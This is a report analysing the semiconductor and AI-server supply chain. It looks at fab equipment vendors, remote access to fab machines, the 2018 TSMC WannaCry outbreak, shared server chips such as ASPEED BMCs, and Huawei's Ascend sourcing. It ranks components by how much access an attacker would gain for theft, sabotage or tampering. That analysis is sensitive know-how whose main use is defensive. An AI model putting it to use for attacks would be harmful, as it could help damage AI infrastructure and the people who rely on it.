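| ASML | Lithography, which prints patterns with light | 100% of EUV |
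| Tokyo Electron | Coating, etching, deposition | 91% of machines that coat wafers with light-sensitive film and develop it |
| Applied Materials | Deposition, ion implantation, polishing | Leads in several kinds of deposition |
| Lam Research | Etching, deposition | A leader in etching |
| KLA | Inspection and measurement | Largest inspection supplier |
| Lasertec (Japan) | Mask inspection | Near-monopoly in EUV mask inspection |

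The figures for Tokyo Electron and Lasertec also come from The Machine Behind AI, an anonymous website, so they are weaker evidence than ASML's. ASML's *Annual Report 2025* confirms that ASML is the only company that makes extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography scanners, the machines that use light of very short wavelength to print a chip's finest layers.

TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025* gives ASML's revenue as $27.5 billion, about a fifth of Yole Group's total. That share understates its reach, because every 3 nm wafer at TSMC passes through ASML's scanners. Memory makers also buy these scanners, so ASML's equipment helps make many HBM dies as well as the GPUs beside them.

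### How vendors reach installed machines

ASML supports its customers around the clock. ASML's *Our business strategy* describes a support engineer in Chandler, Arizona. Colleagues repair a machine on site while he studies its data remotely and plans the work. He has to ask the customer for extra time on the machine, and does so only when he can justify it. Local staff solve about 95% of problems, and ASML's regional specialists help with the rest.

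Vendors also change machines after delivery, so a fab that inspects a machine on arrival still has to trust its maker afterward. In 2025, ASML got €8.2 billion, a quarter of its sales, from service and upgrades, including upgrades that made installed EUV scanners faster.

ASML has used a network called secureWISE for remote work on all its equipment since 2005, according to *A World-Wide-Secure-Web* (Gerhardt, 2025), a talk by an ASML engineer. *Secure Remote Connectivity in Semiconductor* (Abegglen, 2025) describes the controls that the network's owner, PDF Solutions, provides.

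| What the vendor can do | Stated control |
|---|---|
| Download performance data and log files, on request or on a schedule | Malware scan and activity log |
| View the machine's screen | Session log that the fab can replay |
| Take control of the screen | Approval by the fab's operator |
| Send commands | Only commands on an approved list |
| Send software updates | Malware scan |

Gerhardt mentions operator approval only for taking control of the screen. Scheduled downloads run automatically, so the fab presumably approves them once, in advance. A malware scan can detect known malicious code but would probably miss a harmful change to the vendor's own software.

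Most of the data that leaves the fab describes the machines' condition. ASML's scanners have more than 100,000 sensors and moving parts that produce such data, and the company says it cannot access customers' proprietary information. Foundries disclose less about these arrangements. TSMC acknowledges in its *2018 Annual Report* that it shares highly sensitive information with some service providers and cannot be sure that all of them follow its security rules. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN that the company's fabs depend on a "real-time connection with the outside world" for spare parts, engineering software and diagnosis, NBC Bay Area reported.

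The network must also be trusted. When PDF Solutions (2025) announced that it would buy secureWISE for $130 million, more than 100 equipment vendors were using it to reach machines in over 190 fabs. The company said over 90% of the world's fabs for 300-millimetre wafers, the size used for advanced chips, had installed it. By December 2025, Abegglen counted more than 300 manufacturing sites on the network, including contractors that package and test chips (OSATs), and reported that Intel was making the network its standard.

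A shared network gives each fab one connection to guard instead of a hundred, but competing foundries and memory makers probably rely on the same remote-access supplier as a result. In Abegglen's slides, the company that sells the service claims more than 20 years without a breach. An intruder in the network would still have to get past each fab's own approvals and command lists.

### Could ASML switch off machines remotely?

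In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that ASML and TSMC had ways to disable EUV machines if China invaded Taiwan. According to the story, which the Taipei Times (2024) carried, ASML had assured Dutch officials that it could shut the machines down remotely. The sources were anonymous, and ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment. TNW (2024) noted that ASML says on its website that its software "steers and controls" all its lithography systems.

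The report is plausible even if the scanners contain no secret switch, because a vendor that can update a machine's software can probably stop the machine. But neither company has confirmed it on the record. A remote shutdown also might not work if someone had already cut the fab's outside connections.

ASML could also disable its scanners without a connection, though more slowly, by withholding spare parts. Bloomberg's sources said the scanners need so much maintenance that they soon stop working without those parts. TSMC does some routine maintenance itself under a joint service contract, but it still needs ASML's parts.

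The reports are fairly good evidence of ASML's power over supply, but no evidence that it could tamper with a chip.

### Spoiling chips and adding circuits

A saboteur could also make a machine work slightly worse. Chips with lines that are a little too thin or out of place might pass the fab's tests and fail after months of use. ASML says lithography is the only step at which the fab can adjust each chip on a wafer separately. A corrupted scanner might therefore damage only some of the chips. The damage could also be limited to one product, because the scanner loads a different mask and settings for each.

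One scanner handles a great many wafers. ASML rates its main EUV model at 220 an hour:

220 × 24 × 30 ≈ 158,000 wafers a month

Epoch AI's estimate of 400,000 3 nm wafers at TSMC in the last quarter of 2025 is about 133,000 a month. A single scanner running nonstop on one layer could therefore have printed that layer on every wafer. In practice, fabs divide the work among several scanners and record which machine processed each wafer, so engineers could trace a group of similar failures to one machine.

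Adding a chosen function to a chip requires extra transistors and wires, which means new shapes on several layers that line up with one another. A scanner projects a reduced image of the mask onto the wafer. It can shift or blur the image, but it can't draw shapes that the mask doesn't contain. An etcher removes material wherever the printed film leaves the surface exposed. Neither machine receives the netlist, which lists the chip's components and their connections, so malicious software in either one would have no way to tell which transistors belong to a security check, for example.

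Mask writers use electron beams to draw a chip's patterns onto masks from a data file. Leading makers include Japan's NuFlare and Austria's IMS Nanofabrication, in which Intel and TSMC have both bought stakes. A corrupted mask writer could in principle draw altered shapes. But the file describes only shapes, not their purpose, so the attacker would already need to understand the design. They would also need to make matching changes to several masks.

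The software that prepares the file is another possible route. Printing distorts small shapes, so optical proximity correction software alters them in advance to compensate. ASML sells such software and uses AI to make it faster and more accurate. Because the mask is meant to differ from the layout, nobody can check it by comparing the two directly. The mask maker has to simulate what the mask will print and compare the result with the layout, preferably using another company's software.

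A compromised inspection machine could hide what another machine had done, even though it adds nothing to the chip itself. An attacker who compromised only the mask writer would also have to compromise the inspection machine, which usually comes from a different company, to hide the change. But if the attacker altered the data file before it was used for both writing and inspection, the mask would match the file, and even an uncompromised inspection machine would miss the change. Lasertec dominates EUV mask inspection, so it is hard to repeat an inspection on a rival's equipment.

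| Equipment | Stop production | Lower yield or reliability | Add a chosen function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner | Yes | Yes | No practical way |
| Coating, etching or deposition machine | Yes | Yes | No practical way |
| Mask writer | Yes, for new masks | Yes | Possible in principle, with knowledge of the design |
| Mask inspection machine | Yes, by rejecting good masks | Yes, by passing bad ones | Can only hide another party's change |
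| Wafer inspection machine | Yes, with false alarms | Yes, by missing defects | Can only hide another party's change |

### The infection of TSMC's machines in 2018

On the evening of 3 August 2018, a variant of WannaCry began stopping machines in TSMC's fabs. WannaCry was ransomware that had spread by itself through Windows computers worldwide the year before. SupplyChainBrain's *iPhone Chipmaker Blames WannaCry Variant for Plant Closures* (2018) reported that the variant reached facilities in Tainan, Hsinchu and Taichung.

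The malware arrived on a new machine. SupplyChainBrain blamed a supplier that had installed software without scanning it for viruses, while TSMC blamed its own staff for a mistake during installation. Both accounts could be true, since a scan by the supplier or a correct installation by TSMC might have prevented the outbreak. TSMC also admitted that its firewalls had not stopped the malware from spreading.

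By the afternoon of 5 August, TSMC had recovered about 80% of the affected machines, and the rest by the next day. It reported no damage to data and no loss of confidential information (TSMC, 2018).

Published figures for the cost vary because they measure different things. ITPro's *TSMC cyber attack was apparently caused by WannaCry* (2018) mentions $255 million, while TSMC's accounts record a loss of $85 million. TSMC first expected the outbreak to reduce the quarter's revenue by 3% and its gross margin by one percentage point. If revenue was about $8.5 billion, those estimates come to:

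3% × $8.5 billion = $255 million in revenue

1% × $8.5 billion = $85 million in profit

The company soon cut the revenue estimate to no more than 2% and expected to make up the delayed shipments in the next quarter.

WannaCry was not designed for fabs, but it could spread there because machines that do very different jobs often run the same operating system, and fabs are slow to install security updates that might disrupt production. The outbreak is strong evidence that one infected machine could stop others in several cities, so TSMC's sites were not isolated from each other against this kind of attack. It is only weak evidence about whether malware could alter chips, because WannaCry made machines fail and did not change what they printed. Ransomware is also easy to notice, and malware that is harder to detect might have stayed in the fabs longer.

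TSMC responded with an automated system that prevents staff from connecting unprotected machines, and with stronger barriers between machines and between fabs.

### Security standards for fab equipment

In 2022 the industry association SEMI introduced two standards that address the weaknesses behind the outbreak. According to SEMI, TSMC led the work on E187, which sets 12 core requirements for new equipment in areas such as secure operating systems, updates, access control and activity logs. E188 aims to keep malware out when engineers install, repair, update or maintain a machine. SEMI says Ryan Bond of Intel and Richard Howard of Cimetrix, a software firm now owned by PDF Solutions, led that work.

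E187 has spread mainly through chipmakers' purchasing requirements. SEMI reports that in September 2023 TSMC began requiring an E187 checklist for manufacturing equipment that can connect to the internet. Many other leading chipmakers now demand compliance when they buy equipment, according to Manufacturing Dive. On 23 March 2026 SEMI and Taiwan's Administration for Digital Industries launched a certification scheme, effective the same day, according to Digital Policy Alert's *SEMI E187 semiconductor equipment cybersecurity standard certification scheme* (2026).

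Taiwan hopes that foreign equipment suppliers will adopt the standard too. Its digital minister, Lin Yi-jing, said in TaiwanPlus' *Taiwan Sets New Cybersecurity Standards for Chip Suppliers* that the aim is to stop hackers from reaching TSMC through its suppliers.

Older machines will limit the effect of these rules for years. About 95% of the systems ASML sold in the past 30 years are still in use. TSMC was making 3 nm chips before it introduced the checklist, so some of the machines that make today's accelerators are older than the requirement. Certification can show that a machine is well defended against outsiders, but it protects much less against a corrupted update from the vendor, which would arrive through an approved channel.

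Hackers sometimes break into equipment makers. Advantest, a Japanese company that makes machines for testing chips, suffered a ransomware attack in February 2026. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Advantest Discloses Data Breach Months After Ransomware Attack* that in October the company was notifying people whose personal information the hackers had stolen. Stealing personal data is very different from altering a product, and no publicly known intrusion at an equipment maker has led to tampered chips. If hackers did corrupt the software for a widely used tester, hiring a second company to test the chips would help only if that company used a different make of tester.

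## Which supporting chips do most AI servers share?

Most AI servers probably contain a chip from ASPEED, a small Taiwanese company that designs about 70% of the world's baseboard management controllers (BMCs). Nvidia's current racks use ASPEED's chips, as do servers from companies that compete with one another. A few firms also dominate the markets for the other small chips around an accelerator, but it is harder to tell which of these chips rival clouds share because AI companies seldom reveal whose parts they buy.

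| Chip | Job | Leading suppliers | Foundry |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMC | Lets administrators control a server remotely | ASPEED, Nuvoton | TSMC for ASPEED |
| PCIe switch | Forwards data between devices in a server, or between accelerators | Broadcom, Astera Labs, Microchip | Mainly TSMC for Broadcom, probably TSMC for Astera |
| Retimer | Restores a weakened signal | Astera Labs, Broadcom | TSMC for Astera |
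| Power controller | Regulates the voltage a chip receives | Monolithic Power Systems, Infineon, Renesas | Outside foundries for Monolithic Power, partly their own fabs for the others |
| Clock chip | Provides a steady timing signal | SiTime, Renesas, Skyworks | Varies |
| Root-of-trust chip | Checks firmware at start-up | Microchip, ASPEED, Nuvoton, some cloud companies | Mostly undisclosed |

Only the BMC market has a usable public estimate of one supplier's share. The next table shows what is known about three current AI system families.

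| Chip | Nvidia racks | Trainium | TPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMC | ASPEED | Not public | Not public |
| PCIe switch | Usually built into Nvidia's NICs | Probably Astera Labs in Trainium3 | Not public |
| Retimer | Not public | Probably Astera Labs | Not public |
| Power controller | Not public for each board | Not public | Not public |
| Clock chip | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| Root-of-trust chip | Microchip on the BlueField-3 DPU, otherwise not public | Amazon's own Nitro chip | Google's own Titan chip |

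### ASPEED's BMCs

A BMC has its own processor, memory and network port, so it keeps running when the server has crashed or is switched off.

The Taipei Times put ASPEED's share of the world market for baseboard management controllers (BMCs) at 70% in November 2024. An investment blog, brodoginvestment, relays a forecast of 84% for 2026 in *個股報告解析-Aspeed 信驊科技*. But Nuvoton, ASPEED's main rival, is also growing, and Liu (2026) reports in *Nuvoton expects BMC shipments to expand in 2027 as CSPs, startups join* that its new customers include cloud companies. The older 70% figure is therefore safer, though it covers servers of every kind and the share in AI servers may differ.

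The best evidence that Nvidia uses ASPEED's chips is the Linux code for its boards, which has to match the hardware on them. Thai, an Nvidia engineer, submitted code for a GB200 system with ASPEED's AST2600. A kernel change from July 2026, *[PATCH v4 2/2] ARM* (Huang, 2026), adds support for the same chip on Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL compute platform. HPE also lists the AST2600 in its own GB200 servers.

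AI racks contain a surprising number of BMCs. ASPEED told the Taipei Times (2025) that a GB300 NVL72 rack typically has 71, almost one for every GPU, while racks of H100 servers had 15. ASPEED gave no breakdown, but Nvidia's documents explain part of the total. The release notes for the closely related GB200 rack (Nvidia, 2026) list two management controllers in each compute tray, and Nvidia's switch manual describes another BMC in the switch trays. If the GB300 follows the same pattern, its 18 compute trays and 9 switch trays account for:

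18 × 2 + 9 = 45 BMCs

The other 26 are presumably in parts such as DPU cards and power shelves. The number per rack is still rising, and Nuvoton puts it at 120, according to a May 2026 DIGITIMES headline.

ASPEED depends on some of the same manufacturers as the accelerator designers. TSMC makes ASPEED's chips, using a 12 nm process for the new AST2700. 三立新聞網's *訂單直奔27年！股王信驊Q3營收超讚 目標價上衝2萬4* reports that ASPEED has also signed a long-term capacity contract with ASE, which packages accelerators. In December, DIGITIMES's *BMC需求勁揚 信驊卡位封測產能、提前備料* (2026) reported that ASPEED was starting to work with its partners on technology as well as reserving capacity.

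### What a BMC can reach

Nvidia's user guide for the GB200 covers remote power control, resets and firmware updates. Nvidia's *Manual Addition of GB200/GB300 Rack Entries* explains that its cluster management software can use the BMC to control each machine's power. So someone who controlled the BMCs could shut down a cluster using functions that operators rely on every day. They could also install altered firmware on other parts, unless those parts checked it first.

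A BMC can't normally read a model's weights. It usually has a connection to the main processor, but the processor can restrict which memory that connection reaches. If an attacker got past that restriction, the BMC's network port could carry the data away much faster than a hidden channel. At one gigabit a second, a terabyte would take:

8 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits ÷ 10<sup>9</sup> bits per second = 8,000 seconds, or just over two hours

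A transfer that large ought to be obvious on a management network, which normally carries only commands and sensor readings.

Accidental flaws show how far a problem in a shared BMC can spread. In 2019 an IBM engineer disclosed that two generations of ASPEED chips could let software on the main processor read and change the BMC's memory. Servers from several makers were vulnerable because they contained the same chips. In June 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned that attackers were exploiting a flaw in MegaRAC, BMC firmware that many server makers license from AMI. The warning is good evidence that attackers want control of BMCs. However, both cases involved mistakes in design or software, and nobody has publicly identified a trojan in an ASPEED chip.

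### PCIe switches and retimers

A PCIe switch lets several accelerators, NICs and drives share one connection to the server's processor, and it can pass data directly between them. Broadcom sells these switches for AI and ordinary servers.

Nvidia's newer systems need fewer separate PCIe switches because its NICs have included one since the ConnectX-8. A customer who buys such a system has one fewer company to trust, but the NIC becomes more powerful.

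Amazon has gone the other way. Trainium2 chips connect to one another directly, while Trainium3 adds a network of switches between the accelerators, according to SemiAnalysis. Trainium3 chips exchange data over PCIe, so these switches handle traffic that NVLink switches would carry in an Nvidia rack. A single 320-lane switch from Astera Labs, at 64 gigabits a second per lane, could carry this much in each direction:

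320 × 64 gigabits per second ÷ 8 ≈ 2.6 terabytes per second

That exceeds what two Trainium3 chips together can send to other accelerators at full speed. An altered switch in this position could copy or corrupt the partial results of many accelerators.

Amazon has not confirmed which switch it uses, but Astera is the most likely supplier. Amazon holds warrants to buy Astera shares, which it earns by buying Astera's products. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Astera Labs Q3 2026* (2026) reports that Astera's 320-lane switch entered high-volume production in the third quarter of 2026 and became the company's best-selling product line. SemiAnalysis says Amazon buys components from several vendors, so Astera's chips may not be in every Trainium3 system.

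Astera has other large customers. Its filing says that leading cloud companies use its products with both GPUs and their own accelerators. Five direct customers provided 90% of its revenue in the first quarter of 2026, although some are manufacturers that buy on behalf of others. The filing is good evidence that rival clouds share Astera as a supplier, but it doesn't show that they use the same chip. Google's TPUs are a partial exception because they exchange data over Google's own links, which Astera leaves out of its market forecast (Liu, 2026, *Astera Labs sees switch chips becoming biggest revenue driver*).

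A retimer helps a signal travel further across a circuit board or cable. It recovers the original bits and sends a fresh copy, whereas a simple amplifier would strengthen the noise along with the signal. SemiAnalysis notes that retimers also collect data on signal quality, and that Astera was first to market with retimers for two generations of PCIe. Because a retimer handles every bit on its link, it could copy or change unencrypted data. It has access to only that link, unlike a switch, which connects many.

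PCIe includes optional encryption, which would hide the data from a retimer. As with Ethernet, it would hide the data from a switch only if the data stayed encrypted from device to device.

Astera's chips also contain small processors and software called COSMOS, which customers integrate into their own systems. An intruder at Astera might therefore be able to reach installed chips through a software update, without changing any circuits.

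### Power controllers and clock chips

A large GPU runs at roughly one volt or less and can draw more than a thousand amps. A power controller measures the voltage many times a second and adjusts a row of smaller chips that supply the current. SemiAnalysis lists voltage regulators and power modules among the components of the Vera Rubin rack.

Nvidia does not publish the suppliers for each board. In 2025 it named Monolithic Power, Infineon and Renesas among its partners for a planned 800-volt power system, but that doesn't show whose controller sits beside a Rubin GPU. There are no reliable public figures for their shares of this market.

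DIGITIMES's *AI伺服器用電源管理晶片需求竄升 IDM、IC設計訂單爆發* (2026) reports that small and medium-sized Taiwanese chip designers still find the cloud AI market difficult to enter. One Taiwanese firm has joined the supply chains of both Nvidia and AMD, according to DIGITIMES's *GPU功耗飆升帶旺PMIC 登豐卡位NVIDIA、單板價值量拚增5倍* (2026). But the firm specialises in graphics cards and motherboards, so this is weak evidence about AI racks.

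A power controller can destroy the chip it supplies as well as cut its power. In 2023 Zitai Chen and David Oswald of the University of Birmingham showed that software could permanently damage server CPUs by sending commands to their voltage regulators through the server's management circuits. The controllers were genuine, so an attacker may be able to misuse a power controller through the BMC without compromising the company that made it.

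Clock chips have even less access. If their timing signal stops, the chips that depend on it stop, and if it becomes irregular, they may make errors. An attacker could use a clock chip for sabotage but would struggle to choose which calculation went wrong.

### Root-of-trust chips

When a server starts, a root-of-trust chip checks that the server's firmware has a valid digital signature and can block altered firmware from running. The chip may also hold the secret keys the server uses to prove its identity.

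Amazon and Google design their own root-of-trust chips. Nvidia's firmware files for the BlueField-3 DPU refer to the CEC1736, a root-of-trust chip from Microchip. An intruder at one supplier is therefore less likely to reach several clouds through the root-of-trust chip than through the BMC.

An altered root-of-trust chip could approve malicious firmware, but someone would still have to write that firmware and get it onto the server. One company might be in a position to do both. ASPEED sells the AST1060, which protects firmware while a server runs, according to Quartr's *ASPEED Technology (5274) Investor presentation summary*. A server maker that uses it to check an ASPEED BMC relies on ASPEED for both the BMC and the check on its firmware. The AST2700 combines the BMC and the root of trust in one chip.

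### Which chip gives an attacker most access?

This ranking considers theft, corruption and sabotage together:

| Rank | Chip | Main reason | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BMC | Can stop a server, replace firmware and use a network | Operators can isolate the management network |
| 2 | PCIe switch | Handles data from several devices | Encryption from device to device hides the contents |
| 3 | Root-of-trust chip | Decides which firmware may run | The attacker also needs altered firmware |
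| 4 | Retimer | Handles all the data on one link | Encryption hides the contents |
| 5 | Power controller | Can halt or destroy a board | Handles no data |
| 6 | Clock chip | Can halt or disrupt the chips it serves | Handles no data |

The BMC comes first partly because it can often control other chips on the list, including power controllers. The order would change for a specific aim or system. In Trainium3, the switches between accelerators are probably better placed than a BMC to corrupt a training run. For sabotage, power controllers would rank near the top, because a server with damaged boards needs new hardware rather than a restart.

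### Easier targets than accelerators?

Buyers have little commercial reason to study these parts closely. A BMC costs perhaps $15, so the 71 in a GB300 rack would cost about $1,000, in a system that sells for millions of dollars. ASPEED is a small company, with 2024 revenue of NT$6.46 billion (about US$215 million). A small company has fewer employees who could make a malicious change, but probably also has less money to spend on catching one.

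Older manufacturing processes also make substitution easier. TSMC makes the AST2600 on a 28 nm process, and many fabs around the world can produce 28 nm chips. An attacker could in principle have a lookalike made elsewhere, which isn't realistic for a 3 nm GPU. The lookalike would still have to behave like the original and pass any firmware-signature and device-key checks the server maker uses.

In 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese spies had hidden tiny chips on Supermicro server boards that reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon denied the story, US and British security agencies said they had no reason to doubt the denials, and nobody has publicly produced an altered board.

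An attacker who tampered with a widely shared chip could affect many buyers but would find it hard to target just one. An altered version of ASPEED's AST2600 could end up in servers for several rival clouds, as well as banks and universities, and each buyer would have a chance to notice. To alter only the chips bound for one AI company, the attacker would need to know where each batch was going, which a distributor or board manufacturer might know better than ASPEED.

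These chips are also easier to replace than an accelerator or its memory. In the GB300 compute tray, the BMC is on its own card, according to Lenovo Press' *Lenovo NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 Rack Scale AI*. A technician could swap the card and keep the GPUs. Replacing a power controller usually means repairing or replacing the board, but that is still far easier than removing a memory stack from a finished package.

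Operators can isolate BMCs by putting them on a separate network with no route to the internet and letting only a few management servers send them commands. This makes theft through the BMC much harder, but it doesn't stop a BMC that someone has altered to switch off its server on a certain date. Operators must also trust the management servers, which can control thousands of machines at once. They can't isolate a power controller from the GPU it supplies, because the two have to be connected.

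### What Caliptra and OpenTitan let a buyer check

Caliptra and OpenTitan are open designs for roots of trust, so anyone can read their source code. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia launched Caliptra in 2022 as a circuit block that designers can build into larger chips. Google and its partners started OpenTitan in 2019. It includes a design for a complete security chip, of which Nuvoton makes a commercial version.

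When a chip with Caliptra starts, Caliptra first runs a small program that the manufacturer fixed permanently in the hardware. This program checks the signature on the next piece of firmware and calculates the firmware's cryptographic fingerprint. Caliptra combines this fingerprint with a secret unique to the chip to create a key, so different firmware produces a different key. The chip can then sign a report of what it is running.

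A buyer can read and simulate the circuit code, and use formal verification to check whether any input would expose a secret. If the supplier publishes the firmware's source code and build instructions, the buyer can also build the firmware independently and compare its fingerprint with the one in the chip's report. A match is strong evidence that the chip is running the published firmware, provided the chip's report is accurate.

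An open design gives much less assurance about the finished chip, because someone could still add a circuit during layout or manufacturing. The fingerprint covers the chip's firmware but not its transistors, so an altered chip with genuine keys could send a valid report.

The published code also leaves out parts that the manufacturer must supply, such as memory cells, the fuses that store secrets and the analogue source of random numbers. These often come as closed blocks from the foundry or another firm. The rest of the chip may be closed as well. ServeTheHome reports that ASPEED's AST2700 includes Caliptra, but the open code describes only Caliptra, not the circuits that control the server.

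A laboratory can check a sample by removing the chip's layers one at a time, photographing them with an electron microscope and comparing the images with the layout. Researchers have done this on chips made with processes as fine as 28 nm, so it might work on an AST2600, but a 12 nm AST2700 would be harder to check. The buyer would need the manufacturer's layout file, which isn't included with open source code, and would have to prove that the layout matches the code. The process destroys the sample, so the buyer must assume that the chips in the servers are the same.

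Open designs may also make rival companies depend on the same code. Caliptra reuses some of OpenTitan's circuits, so a weakness in those circuits could affect chips based on either project. But more engineers can check an open design for such weaknesses than can check a closed one.

Adoption is slow in the BMC, the part that matters most here. Nvidia's Vera Rubin compute platform uses the AST2600, a BMC that came before ASPEED adopted Caliptra. ASPEED Technology (2026) announced in August that it would also demonstrate OpenPRoT, an open architecture for protecting a server's firmware, but buyers of today's Nvidia racks still rely on ASPEED's closed design.

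## How do the trust points of Chinese AI clusters differ?

Huawei, a Chinese telecoms equipment company, supplies the accelerators for China's largest domestic AI clusters. It designs most of the main chips in these clusters, and SMIC, China's leading foundry, makes the logic dies for the newest accelerators. So a buyer of a Huawei cluster deals with fewer companies than a buyer of Nvidia racks. But the two supply chains overlap. Many installed Huawei accelerators contain dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea, SMIC's fabs depend on foreign machines, and Chinese AI companies still run large numbers of Nvidia chips.

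### What teardowns found in the Ascend 910C

The Ascend 910C, Huawei's most capable accelerator in 2025, combines two logic dies with eight stacks of HBM. The research firm TechInsights took several samples apart, concluded that TSMC had made the logic dies, and found parts from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). GMX's *Huawei ‘powered top AI chips with tech from Samsung’* identifies the memory as HBM2E, which is three generations older than HBM4. The teardowns are strong evidence about the samples, but they don't show what share of all 910Cs contain the same parts.

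US rules have barred TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei since 2020. Epoch AI says Huawei got around them by buying about $500 million of 7 nm wafers through Sophgo, which Epoch describes as a shell company. Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, has denied doing business with Huawei. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo in October 2024, after a TSMC die turned up in an older Huawei chip, the Ascend 910B.

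Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, estimate that Huawei received more than 2.9 million dies this way. They put Ascend production at 507,000 units in 2024, mostly 910Bs with one die each, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. If all the 2024 units were 910Bs, the two years needed:

507,000 + 152,000 + (2 × 653,000) ≈ 2.0 million dies

If packaging ruined a fifth of the dies, as Epoch AI assumes, Huawei would have needed about 2.5 million. TSMC's dies alone could therefore have supplied every Ascend made in those two years. But SMIC was also making Ascend dies, so the share that came from each company is unknown.

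Hiding its identity from TSMC may have given Huawei some protection against tampering, because an attacker at TSMC who wanted to sabotage Huawei's chips would first have had to find out which ones were Huawei's. But Huawei could hardly ask TSMC to help investigate a suspicious die.

Huawei got much of its memory in a rush after the US announced controls on HBM exports to China on 2 December 2024, with full compliance required by 31 December. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China between those dates, out of 11.4 million in total. Including stacks from other suppliers, China obtained about 13 million, enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's 910C chips.

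### How much has Huawei replaced?

Huawei's current accelerator, the Ascend 950, comes in two versions. The 950PR is for reading prompts, which needs a lot of arithmetic but less memory speed. The 950DT has faster memory for writing answers. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascends in 2026:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Logic dies | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | SMIC | Slower memory, probably from CXMT |
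| 910C | 430,000 | TSMC or SMIC | Mostly stockpiled Samsung HBM |
| 950DT | 240,000 | SMIC | HBM from CXMT and XMC |
| 950DT | 80,000 | SMIC | Smuggled foreign HBM |

CXMT is China's largest DRAM maker, and XMC is a smaller Chinese chipmaker. By these figures, about a third of the Ascends produced in 2026 have foreign HBM. The share is higher for the installed fleet. The Ascends produced in 2024 and 2025 probably all used foreign HBM, because China made very little of its own. If so, about 1.8 million of the 2.8 million Ascends produced over the three years contain it. An attacker who had altered Samsung's older HBM stacks could still reach a large part of China's Ascends at the end of 2026.

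The memory column comes from a model of what Huawei could obtain. The figure for smuggled memory is especially speculative because Epoch AI inferred it from unusual revenue at two distributors and an assumed price per gigabyte.

The evidence that SMIC makes the 950's logic dies is better but still indirect, because no one has published a teardown of a 950. Epoch AI believes the 950 uses N+3, SMIC's best process in mass production. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified N+3 in a Huawei phone chip, and Ahmad and Wagner's *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?* (2026) found that it packs transistors about as densely as TSMC's N6, an improved 7 nm process. But TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) argued in March that too few large AI dies made on N+3 would work for the process to be viable.

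Die size may resolve the disagreement. Huawei reduced each logic die from about 665 square millimetres in the 910C to about 400 in the 950, and smaller dies are less likely to contain a defect. Huawei also accepted much lower performance than that of Nvidia's chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's total 2026 output will provide less than 4% as much computing capacity as Nvidia's.

SMIC may not remain the only Chinese foundry for these chips. Patel and colleagues believe Huawei owns and staffs a growing network of fabs under other company names. *Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust?* (2026) relays a claim that there are at least 11 of these fabs, including memory fabs run with the state-controlled firm SwaySure. Huawei denies this. If the claim is true, Huawei would both design and fabricate some Ascends, and customers would lose the chance of an independent foundry noticing a strange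 change to a layout.

### Who makes Huawei's memory?

Huawei brands the memory in its 950 chips as HiBL and HiZQ. TrendForce relays a Chinese report that the 950PR is the first Ascend chip with HBM that Huawei developed itself. Epoch AI thinks the 950PR's memory is closer to LPDDR, the low-power memory used in phones, because a purported photograph shows the memory too far from the logic dies for HBM. The memory's bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes a second, half that of the 910C, also supports this view.

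The source of the faster memory in the 950DT is even less clear. In *China's memory giants have a record year*, Downing (2026) reported in November that no Chinese company yet made HBM in volume, and that Huawei was shipping its own HBM "without a named source". Tom's Hardware reported that CXMT had sent Huawei samples of HBM3 and planned mass production in 2026. CXMT is therefore the obvious candidate, but customers cannot tell from public information whose staff could have altered the memory.

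Huawei appears to be designing the HBM stacks. It will present an HBM design at an engineering conference in February 2027, according to すまほん!!'s *米規制で入手しにくい部品を自前で。ファーウェイ、AI用メモリー「HBM」新設計* (2026). CFi.CN's *华为自研HBM突破封测瓶颈* (2026) describes five bonded layers with a memory controller inside the stack. Nvidia also plans to move part of its memory control into the stack. The added logic gives whoever makes the layer containing the controller more room to hide a circuit.

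Foreign memory may also remain in the next generation. According to a report in The Information, summarised in *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026), Huawei has told some customers that the Ascend 960DT will run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and has asked some of them to find that memory themselves. The report describes how smugglers exploit a gap in US rules, which ban exports of HBM on its own but restrict packaged chips based on their processors. Packaging firms in Taiwan, South Korea and Southeast Asia attach good memory to nearly worthless processors. Couriers carry the packages from Hong Kong into mainland China, where workshops remove the memory, often cracking it.

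The Information spoke to smugglers and Huawei customers but, as TechRadar pointed out, gave no shipment volumes, seizures or company names. Samsung and SK Hynix said they comply with export rules, and SK Hynix said it has not supplied Huawei since 2020.

If the report is accurate, a stack of memory passes through a foreign packaging firm, couriers and a workshop before it reaches an Ascend. None of them could easily change its circuits, but any of them could substitute a rejected or second-hand stack. High prices give them good reason to. A broker in Shenzhen put one HBM3E unit at about $4,000, up from several hundred a year earlier. At that price, the four stacks in the smaller 950DT would cost about $16,000. That is over 40% of the roughly $37,000 Huawei now asks for the card, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026).

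### Packaging and the other chips in a Huawei cluster

Huawei can't use TSMC's CoWoS packaging, so it relies on Chinese packaging firms. China has large, experienced ones, such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian, but Huawei does not publish which firm packages which Ascend chip. JCET and Tongfu are also building lines to turn CXMT's wafers into HBM stacks. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron do that work themselves, so a Chinese stack may involve two companies, compared with one for a Korean stack.

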